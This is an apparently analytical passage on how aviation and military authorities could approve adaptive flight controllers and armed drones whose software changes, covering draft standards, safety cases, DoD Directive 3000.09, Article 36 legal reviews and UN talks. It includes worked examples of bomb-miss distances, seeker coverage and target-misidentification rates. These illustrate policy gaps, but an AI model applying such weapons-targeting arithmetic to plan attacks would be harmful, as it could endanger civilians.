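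The most advanced attempt to adapt the civil rules is ARP6983, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019, and SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what such a standard would need. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a chip design for running neural networks, describes the draft's development process as two Vs joined into a W. In the first V, engineers design and validate the trained model. In the second, they implement it on the aircraft's computer and verify it there, relying heavily on DO-178C. According to the paper, regulators are expected to accept the standard as a way to comply with their rules.

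According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue of the draft standard allows only supervised learning before use and excludes learning during operation to limit risk. It also stops at level C, for failures that are serious but don't normally kill anyone. A learned autopilot whose failure could make a large drone crash into a town would need a higher level, so its maker couldn't rely on this standard alone. A second issue is supposed to add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

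Even the narrow first issue is late. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee planned to publish the issue in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. A study of what reinforcement learning would require has a target date of June 2027.

EASA has worked on guidance and binding rules in parallel. Its March 2024 concept paper contains objectives for machine learning that applicants can already use in certification projects, although the agency calls them neither definitive nor detailed guidance. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent, as with many drones. These additions are useful for frozen policies, but including reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether an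 aircraft may keep learning in flight, because a policy trained this way doesn't have to keep learning after training.

According to EASA, the rulemaking began in November 2025 with a proposal that responds to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes it as a general framework that covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with other techniques to be added later. EASA lists makers of unmanned aircraft among those the rules will affect. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency hadn't answered the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. EASA's announcements of these proposals don't mention a way to approve software that learns in flight.

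| Document | Status in late 2026 | Learning before use | Learning in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | Draft | Supervised only, up to level C | Excluded |
| EASA's concept paper, third issue | Proposal, comments closed in August | Adds reinforcement learning | No approval route announced |
| EASA's first rule proposal | Awaiting responses to comments | Supervised and unsupervised | No approval route announced |

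EASA's rules don't bind military authorities, but those authorities often adopt civil standards and could adopt these. A maker of an L1 controller might also avoid them by arguing that the controller has no trained model, so it isn't machine learning and DO-178C is enough. That argument is reasonable for the code, but the authority would still be unsure which gains the software will reach.

### Safety cases for ground vehicles

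UL 4600 is a voluntary US standard, first published in 2020, for road vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It doesn't prescribe a design or a set of tests, but it lists many topics that the argument must address, including machine learning. An independent assessor checks the safety case for gaps. After delivery, the developer tracks indicators of whether the claims are still true.

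UL 4600 suits an adaptive ground robot better than DO-178C does. The developer can claim directly that no sequence of corrections will make the robot drive into a person standing two metres away, and support the claim with gain limits, braking tests and a monitor. If the robots' gains drift further in service than the developer assumed in the safety case, an indicator can show this before an accident happens. UL 4600 doesn't fit perfectly, because a person drives robots like the GVR-Bot much of the time, and because the standard sets no required level of safety, so a military board would have to choose one.

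A well-known weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for about thirty years. The review led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority. A similar mistake with an adaptive controller would be to treat a thousand uneventful hours of operation as proof that its gains can't reach unsafe values.

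### Four routes to approval

**Freezing the controller** means that the engineers finish all learning before approval, and the authority approves one fixed version. This fits the existing rules best and is the only route that the draft ARP6983 allows. A frozen controller may still adjust to damage. Kim and colleagues' quadrotor policy has fixed weights but changes its behaviour according to the last second of motion. However, they trained it by reinforcement learning, which the first issue of ARP6983 leaves out. Every retrained version needs a new approval, and the controller may not cope with damage unlike anything in its training data.

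The authority can approve **adaptation within fixed limits** by setting a range for each gain, and usually a maximum rate of change, instead of a single value. In the running example, where b is the actuator's effectiveness and orders take 0.2 seconds to act, the vehicle is stable if b times the size of the feedback gain is between 1 and about 7.2. If the approval limits the gain to between −2.4 and −7, the vehicle is stable at every fixed setting for any b from 1 down to 0.43. The engineers only have to check two extremes, the weakest actuator with a gain of −2.4 and a healthy one with a gain of −7.

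However, the original gain of −3 is one of the permitted settings, so it too would have kept the vehicle stable through all that damage. For any vehicle, if every permitted gain is stable with every listed fault, so is the original gain. Adaptation within these limits still improves the handling, and when b is 0.5 it doubles the largest safe command. But damage bad enough to make the original control law unstable requires gains that would be dangerous on a healthy vehicle. Approval then depends on the update law setting the gain correctly, which is much harder to prove than the safety of a pair of limits.

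The number of combinations to test also grows quickly with the number of parameters. Trying ten values for each of the GVR-Bot's four correction factors gives 10,000 combinations, which are easy to check in a simulator. Trying ten values for each of twenty network weights would give 10²⁰ combinations.

The authority can approve a simple monitor and backup to a high standard and accept weaker evidence for the adaptive controller. Civil guidance on aircraft systems already allows a similar arrangement. If a catastrophe can happen only when two independent parts both fail, developers can build one to level A and the other to level C. Level C is also the highest level in the draft ARP6983, so a frozen learned controller with a level A monitor could fit, but an adaptive controller would still fall outside the draft's scope.

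Under MIL-STD-882E, a monitor does less to reduce the required analysis and testing. Software that could cause a death needs the most rigorous level of both, even if an independent mechanism has time to intervene. The requirement drops one level only if a separate controller must complete the software's commands and there are redundant, independent protections against each hazard.

**The authority can approve the updating process.** It examines how the developer collects data, retrains, tests and releases new versions, and accepts any version that passes the tests. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for some medical devices by approving a described set of changes in advance. A military fleet would then not need a new approval after every update.

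The final tests have to be very good, because the fleet depends on them at every update. If 1% of proposed updates were dangerous and still passed the tests, weekly updates would carry a 41% chance of at least one dangerous release in a year. Releasing each version to a few vehicles first and keeping the old version ready to reinstall would limit the damage.

The Pentagon's purchasing system may also struggle to keep pace with models and data that keep changing. Lugo and Davis (2026) examine whether its Software Acquisition Pathway, a faster way to buy software, can do so in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* Faster buying also doesn't guarantee faster approval, since a programme can sign a contract for weekly updates without any airworthiness authority agreeing to accept them.

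This process suits fleet updates. An aircraft that adapts in flight would have to run it on board and finish the tests in a fraction of a second, which in practice means it needs both a monitor and gain limits.

### An argument for an adaptive autopilot

Suppose a manufacturer seeks approval for a large drone whose autopilot adapts within limits and has a monitor and a backup. The overall claim is that the software makes the drone less likely to be lost and doesn't endanger people on the ground. This claim could rest on six narrower ones.

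| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The code carries out the update law correctly | DO-178C reviews, traces and tests | Strong, because the code is fixed |
| Every flight starts with approved gains | A reset and an automatic check before take-off | Strong |
| The undamaged drone is stable at every permitted gain, and while the gain is changing | Analysis, bench tests with the real computer, flights at the extremes | Fairly strong, if the model includes the real delays and the flexing of the airframe |
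| The autopilot recovers from each listed fault at least 90% of the time | Independent test runs with varied flight histories | Moderate, and more tests would improve it |
| The list includes most of the faults that cause losses | Accident and combat records | Weak, because the records are few and often incomplete |
| If adaptation goes wrong, the monitor and backup save the drone even when it is damaged | Proof for the healthy drone, tests on some damaged ones | **Weakest** |

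The last claim is the weakest, partly because the others depend on it. The manufacturer admits that the autopilot will sometimes fail to recover and that the fault list is incomplete, and relies on the monitor to contain the harm in both cases. But after damage, the monitor needs an estimate of how much control authority is left. If it uses the same sensors as the adaptive controller, one bad sensor can cause errors in both. The manufacturer then can't calculate the chance that both fail by multiplying their separate chances of failure, because the failures aren't independent.

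The fault list is arguably weaker, because no amount of testing will reveal a fault that nobody thought of. But an unlisted fault would often destroy the drone under a conventional control law too, so this is less of an objection to adaptation in particular. The authority should worry most about adaptation that turns a survivable fault into a crash, which the monitor is meant to prevent.

The manufacturer can give the monitor its own sensors and prove that the backup works at the lowest effectiveness on the fault list. It can also make a smaller claim. The approval might then allow normal missions while the drone is undamaged but require it to fly home over unpopulated areas as soon as the software detects damage. Such restrictions are routine in airworthiness work, and this one has little effect on missions because a damaged drone should usually return anyway.

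### The Pentagon's rule on AI-generated code

The Department of War (DoW) instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September 2026, mostly addresses a different problem, the use of AI to write software. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Defense Department (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026). The instruction requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and check it for logical errors and safety problems before adding it to the codebase, and they remain accountable for it.

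The rule works well when an engineer uses an AI coding assistant to write part of an autopilot. The instruction covers firmware, so it applies to the autopilot, but it exempts software funded as research or as a prototype until the military acquires it or uses it in operations. The rule is harder to apply to a retrained network. A person can review the training data and test results, but can't usefully search the 21 million parameters of the GVR-Bot's camera network for a logical error.

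Neither reading of the rule works for adaptation in flight. If every change of gain counted as an AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, a controller that runs 20 times a second could need 72,000 approvals an hour. If these changes don't count, a person reviews the update law once and nobody reviews the gains it produces. The second reading fits the text better, because DoW defines software in terms of programs and instructions, and a gain is a number that the instructions act on. But pilot B's trouble with the NF-15B came largely from one weight that had grown during the flight, which a reviewer could not have found by reading the code beforehand.

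A more relevant part of the instruction requires the armed service or defence agency responsible for each capability that uses AI to set measurable performance benchmarks, verify them before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation. Tracking error would be a poor benchmark, because adaptation can keep it small even when an actuator is failing. The gains and the share of each actuator's range in use would be better choices. Human review is impossible in the air, but between flights an engineer could check how far a drone's gains had moved before clearing it to fly again.

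## Approving an armed vehicle whose software changes

Airworthiness approval covers safe flight but doesn't authorise anyone to arm the vehicle. In the United States, an armed vehicle must also pass a legal review and comply with the Department of Defense (DoD) policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, whose current public version dates from January 2023. The directive classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target, regardless of whether the software learns. Learning matters later, when someone has to decide whether a changed weapon is still the one officials approved.

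### Who selects the target

The directive defines three categories:

- **Semi-autonomous weapon system.** Once activated, it should engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- **Autonomous weapon system.** Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- **Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.** It also selects its own targets, but an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

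Even in a semi-autonomous weapon, software can track possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose the moment to fire and steer a missile onto the target. A weapon can also be autonomous without learning. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s and arguably fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

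A specific target group is a discrete group, such as one formation of tanks, not a whole class of targets or every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could by then be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If the drones search that area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected.

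The category also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator watches. According to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each target, which in practice makes the drone semi-autonomous. Different orders could put such a drone in another category even if its software stayed the same.

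### Human judgment and senior review

Weapons in all three categories must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the term flexible, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. A commander can exercise judgment without manual control by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon and then letting it operate alone.

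This flexibility makes the phrase hard to test. Another clause, more useful to engineers, requires the weapon to complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or prompt the operator for further input.

Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon has passed a legal review, and that someone will monitor it for changes that could cause failures. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

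Fielding means operational use, even of prototypes, but not tests, exercises or experiments. Drones in combat are in operational use, so the Pentagon's plan to let combat performance decide which ones it buys doesn't exempt them from the review.

Four groups of weapons don't need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or mass attacks, if they select only objects as targets and not people
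- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again by selecting only objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The directive sets out a way to approve fully autonomous weapons. This supports the view of the Congressional Research Service, which rejects the description of the directive as a ban, common in news reports. Just Security reads the directive as showing that the military doesn't currently authorise offensive weapons of this kind, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly.

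### Testing again after a change

The testing rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the military buys them. Testers must use realistic conditions, allow for an enemy who takes countermeasures, and analyse unexpected emergent behaviour. For weapons that use AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data.

After the first round of operational tests, the directive requires any further change to go through appropriate testing to show that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of what might cause such a change, but the directive's clause on re-testing doesn't mention learning. The clause should still cover learned changes, because its purpose is to catch degraded safety features, and these are as dangerous to people near the weapon when an update law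 degrades them as when an engineer does. However, a manufacturer could argue from the omission that the clause covers only changes that engineers make.

The clause also calls for extra tests of each new or revised "operating state" if the Pentagon's operational test office asks for them. The directive defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system. Read literally, that definition includes an adaptive controller's gains. On that reading, if the GVR-Bot were armed, each of the 10,000 combinations of correction factors counted earlier would be a separate operating state.

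Reading the operating states as modes is more workable. A drone might have five: healthy, adapting to damage, under backup control, out of radio contact, and returning home. Testers would check the whole permitted range of gains once for each mode. They would also check the 20 possible switches from one mode to another, which form the directive's "state transition matrix". If new software let the drone fire while under backup control, for example, that would be a new operating state and could require another operational test of the whole weapon.

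Without monitoring, nobody may notice that adaptive software has changed and needs another test. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, which included weapons and other tools. Officials for three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but the finding is still worrying.

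### Three armed drones

Three invented drones show how much depends on which software adapts. Each has passed its first operational tests.

| What adapts | Category | Senior review | What re-testing should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control only | Semi-autonomous, if the operator selects the targets | No | The drone still ends or refers back engagements that it can't complete as intended |
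| Weapon aim or release limits | Semi-autonomous, if the operator selects the targets | No | Misses stay within the approved limits at every permitted setting |
| Target selection | Autonomous, if the drone can engage its own choice of target | Usually twice, and again after a substantial change | The drone still selects only the kinds of target that officials approved |

**Flight control.** The first drone adapts to damage, but the operator selects every target, so it needs no senior review. If it were unarmed, the directive wouldn't apply to it. Adaptation can still affect an attack that the operator has authorised. Suppose the target is 10 kilometres away and the authorisation lasts four minutes. At 50 metres a second, the drone arrives after 3 minutes 20 seconds. If damage slows it to 35 metres a second, it arrives after 4 minutes 46 seconds, when the authorisation has expired and a school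 bus may have stopped beside the target. The drone must turn away or request authorisation again, so the flight controller must report the lower speed to the software that tracks the authorisation.

**Aim and release limits.** The second drone drops unguided bombs. Without air resistance, a bomb released in level flight at 50 metres a second and a height of 1,000 metres lands 714 metres ahead of the release point. If the aiming software assumes level flight but the drone is climbing at 2 degrees, the bomb lands 8.5 metres too far, and at 5 degrees it lands about 20 metres too far. Engineers might set a limit that keeps the bombs locked whenever the drone is climbing or diving at more than 2 degrees. A damaged drone that can't fly that steadily would rarely be able to attack, so software that learned to complete more missions might widen the limit to 5 degrees.

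The operator would still select the targets, so the drone would remain semi-autonomous and no senior official would have to review the change. This is a weakness of classifying weapons by target selection alone. But the directive's definition of an unintended engagement includes unacceptable collateral damage, so testers have good grounds to object. A simpler solution is to keep the release limits outside the part of the software that adapts. The damaged drone then can't carry out some attacks, which is usually the better outcome.

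Homing missiles raise a similar problem. The directive counts a missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximise the chance that its seeker will find only the selected targets. Suppose the seeker switches on 2 kilometres from the target and covers 5 degrees on every side, which at that distance is a circle with a radius of 175 metres. If a damaged drone launches the missile 3 degrees off course, the centre of the circle moves by 105 metres. A vehicle 250 metres from the target, previously outside the circle, may now be inside it. The procedures that justified the missile's classification then no longer work as the crew expects, even though the missile itself hasn't changed.

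**Target selection.** The third drone also learns which vehicles to attack. If it only suggests targets and the operator selects them, it is still semi-autonomous. The quality of its suggestions then matters a lot, because an operator watching several vehicles may not check each suggestion carefully. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 vehicles the drone sees are enemy tanks, and it correctly identifies 9 of them. If it also mistakes one civilian vehicle for a tank, 9 of its 10 suggestions are right. If it learns from misleading data and mistakes 10 civilian vehicles for tanks, fewer than half of its suggestions are right, even though its overall accuracy falls only from 99.8% to 98.9%.

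If the drone can choose and attack targets on its own, it needs senior review before development and again before fielding. It must repeat both reviews if its algorithms or intended targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The directive sets no numerical threshold for such changes. A fall of 0.9 percentage points in accuracy puts ten times as many civilian vehicles at risk, though the manufacturer might consider it minor. The original approval should therefore specify which measurements count and how much each may change.

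In practice, this favours updating the software between missions, so that engineers can test each version before it flies. An aircraft that relearned its targets during a mission could fall outside its approval before anyone had seen the change, and the three senior officials could not review the change during the flight.

One notable exception to senior review is an operator-supervised weapon that protects an uncrewed vehicle from incoming drones, even if the weapon learns what an incoming drone looks like. The argument for the exemption is that the targets are objects rather than people and the attack may leave no time for a decision. The weapon could still hit a friendly aircraft by mistake, so the ordinary testing rules and the legal review matter more for these weapons.

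### Legal review and Article 36

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires each member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers ask whether forces can aim the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a treaty bans it. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the results. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

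Article 36 does not mention weapons that change after a state adopts them. In a 2006 guide to Article 36 reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took the view that a modified weapon needs a new review. DoD likewise requires a legal review of any intended modification to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The word "intended" fits a software update better than adaptation during use, because nobody decides on each new value of a control gain.

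A weapon that learns in use arguably never needs a fresh review if the lawyers approved the learning process along with the weapon and knew how far that process could change it. They could approve a range of settings, as an airworthiness authority might, and require another review if the weapon leaves that range. Without such a range, the lawyers approved a weapon whose later behaviour they could not judge.

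The drone that adapts only its flight control would usually not need a new review, because the change doesn't affect what the weapon hits. The drone with adjustable release limits may need one. Suppose the lawyers assumed that half of its bombs would land within 10 metres of the target. If that distance grows to 20 metres, the circle that contains half of the bombs has four times the area, and an attack that is lawful beside an empty warehouse may be unlawful beside a clinic. For the drone that learns to select targets, any change in what it recognises as a target affects a central part of the review.

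Reviewers may also have little time. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that defend against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that it calls for legal reviews within 10 days of the lawyers receiving the information they need. The memo also forbids the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Ten days may be plenty for a familiar gun on a new mount, but it is enough for a weapon that learns only if the manufacturer's information includes tests covering the range of ways the software could change. The memo applies only to counter-drone systems, which include the kind of defensive weapon that can skip senior review.

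### A replacement for the 2023 directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon had published no update by late September, and Vincent's report of 2 December on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't mention one. The 2023 version remains the best public guide, but an unpublished update may exist, so a manufacturer should ask the Pentagon which text applies.

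The memorandum suggests what a new text might contain. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining a level of performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is what self-repairing control is meant to do. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is harder if the software hides damage or changes faster than its operator can follow.

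Another clause, which could affect updates to a fleet's software, requires the Pentagon to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer that retrains an autopilot every week would have to tell the government about each material change. If the autopilot adapts on board, the government would presumably have to approve the limits of those changes in advance.

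Specialists disagree more about what an updated directive should do than about whether to update it. Just Security argues for keeping the directive's structure and clarifying its definitions, particularly that of a specific target group. It also raises the question of how the rules would apply when several connected programs plan an attack together, since the current categories describe individual weapons. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, urged troops to be very careful about how they use AI in lethal operations, according to the Associated Press article *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

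In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg News saw a copy, and NDTV carries Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

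The same chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that people remain involved in all critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the chapter, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. Doctrine doesn't approve any particular weapon, so an autonomous drone would still need whatever review the directive requires.

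### What Congress can change

The Pentagon can rewrite a directive without a vote in Congress. Congress has so far mainly required the Pentagon to report what it does. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the change. The Pentagon must also report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and must tell Congress when it waives a senior review. Committee members could learn about a new directive before the public does.

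Stricter limits became a public issue in early 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude model in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use any such model in an autonomous weapon. Amodei's argument concerns the choice of targets and has little bearing on an L1 autopilot, a far simpler program with a narrower job.

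By late April Congress had passed no law on how the Pentagon uses AI models or how reliable they must be, though members had introduced bills, including S. 4113. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could turn the directive's requirements into law or withhold money from certain uses. Writing the 2023 directive into law would stop the Pentagon from weakening it on its own, but would also keep its gaps, including the lack of senior review when software changes a weapon's release limits.

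The politics may shift in 2027. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will control the committees from 3 January 2027, with Jack Reed in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In September 2026 the treaty's group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible international instrument. Negotiators reportedly removed wording that would have required the weapons to operate predictably and reliably.

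Those words would have mattered for learning software, because a strict reading of "predictable" could rule out any weapon that changes in use. A looser reading would require the maker to show that the weapon stays within known limits, much as a careful airworthiness authority would. Without the words, each state decides how much predictability to demand.

The review conference that followed ended early on 21 November. Member states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, and around 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed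 that approach. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked the proposal.

In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated target identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. Adaptive control could support this argument, because a damaged drone that flies steadily is more likely to hit the target its operator chose. But the argument depends on measurements of strike accuracy, and trials of adaptive control have so far mostly measured how well vehicles follow a path or respond to a pilot.

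The ICRC starts from the duties of the weapon's user, who must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that users of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its objection is stronger if the weapon keeps learning in use, because even a user who knew it well last month may not be able to predict what it does today.

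Human Rights Watch puts more weight on responsibility. In its 2015 report *Mind the Gap*, it argued that nobody might be legally answerable for an unlawful killing by a fully autonomous weapon, because neither the commander nor the programmer could have foreseen it. Both could more easily claim this if the weapon had changed since the programmer last saw it. A record of each change and a named official who approved its limits would weaken that defence, though they wouldn't settle who is guilty of a crime. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), groups including Human Rights Watch criticised the November result as a postponement while the technology advances.

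These objections carry little weight for a drone that adapts only its flight control and whose operator chooses every target. They become much stronger once the software can affect where a bomb lands, but the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Even a binding agreement in 2028 might therefore leave approval of a drone with adjustable release limits to the testers and lawyers of the country that owns it.
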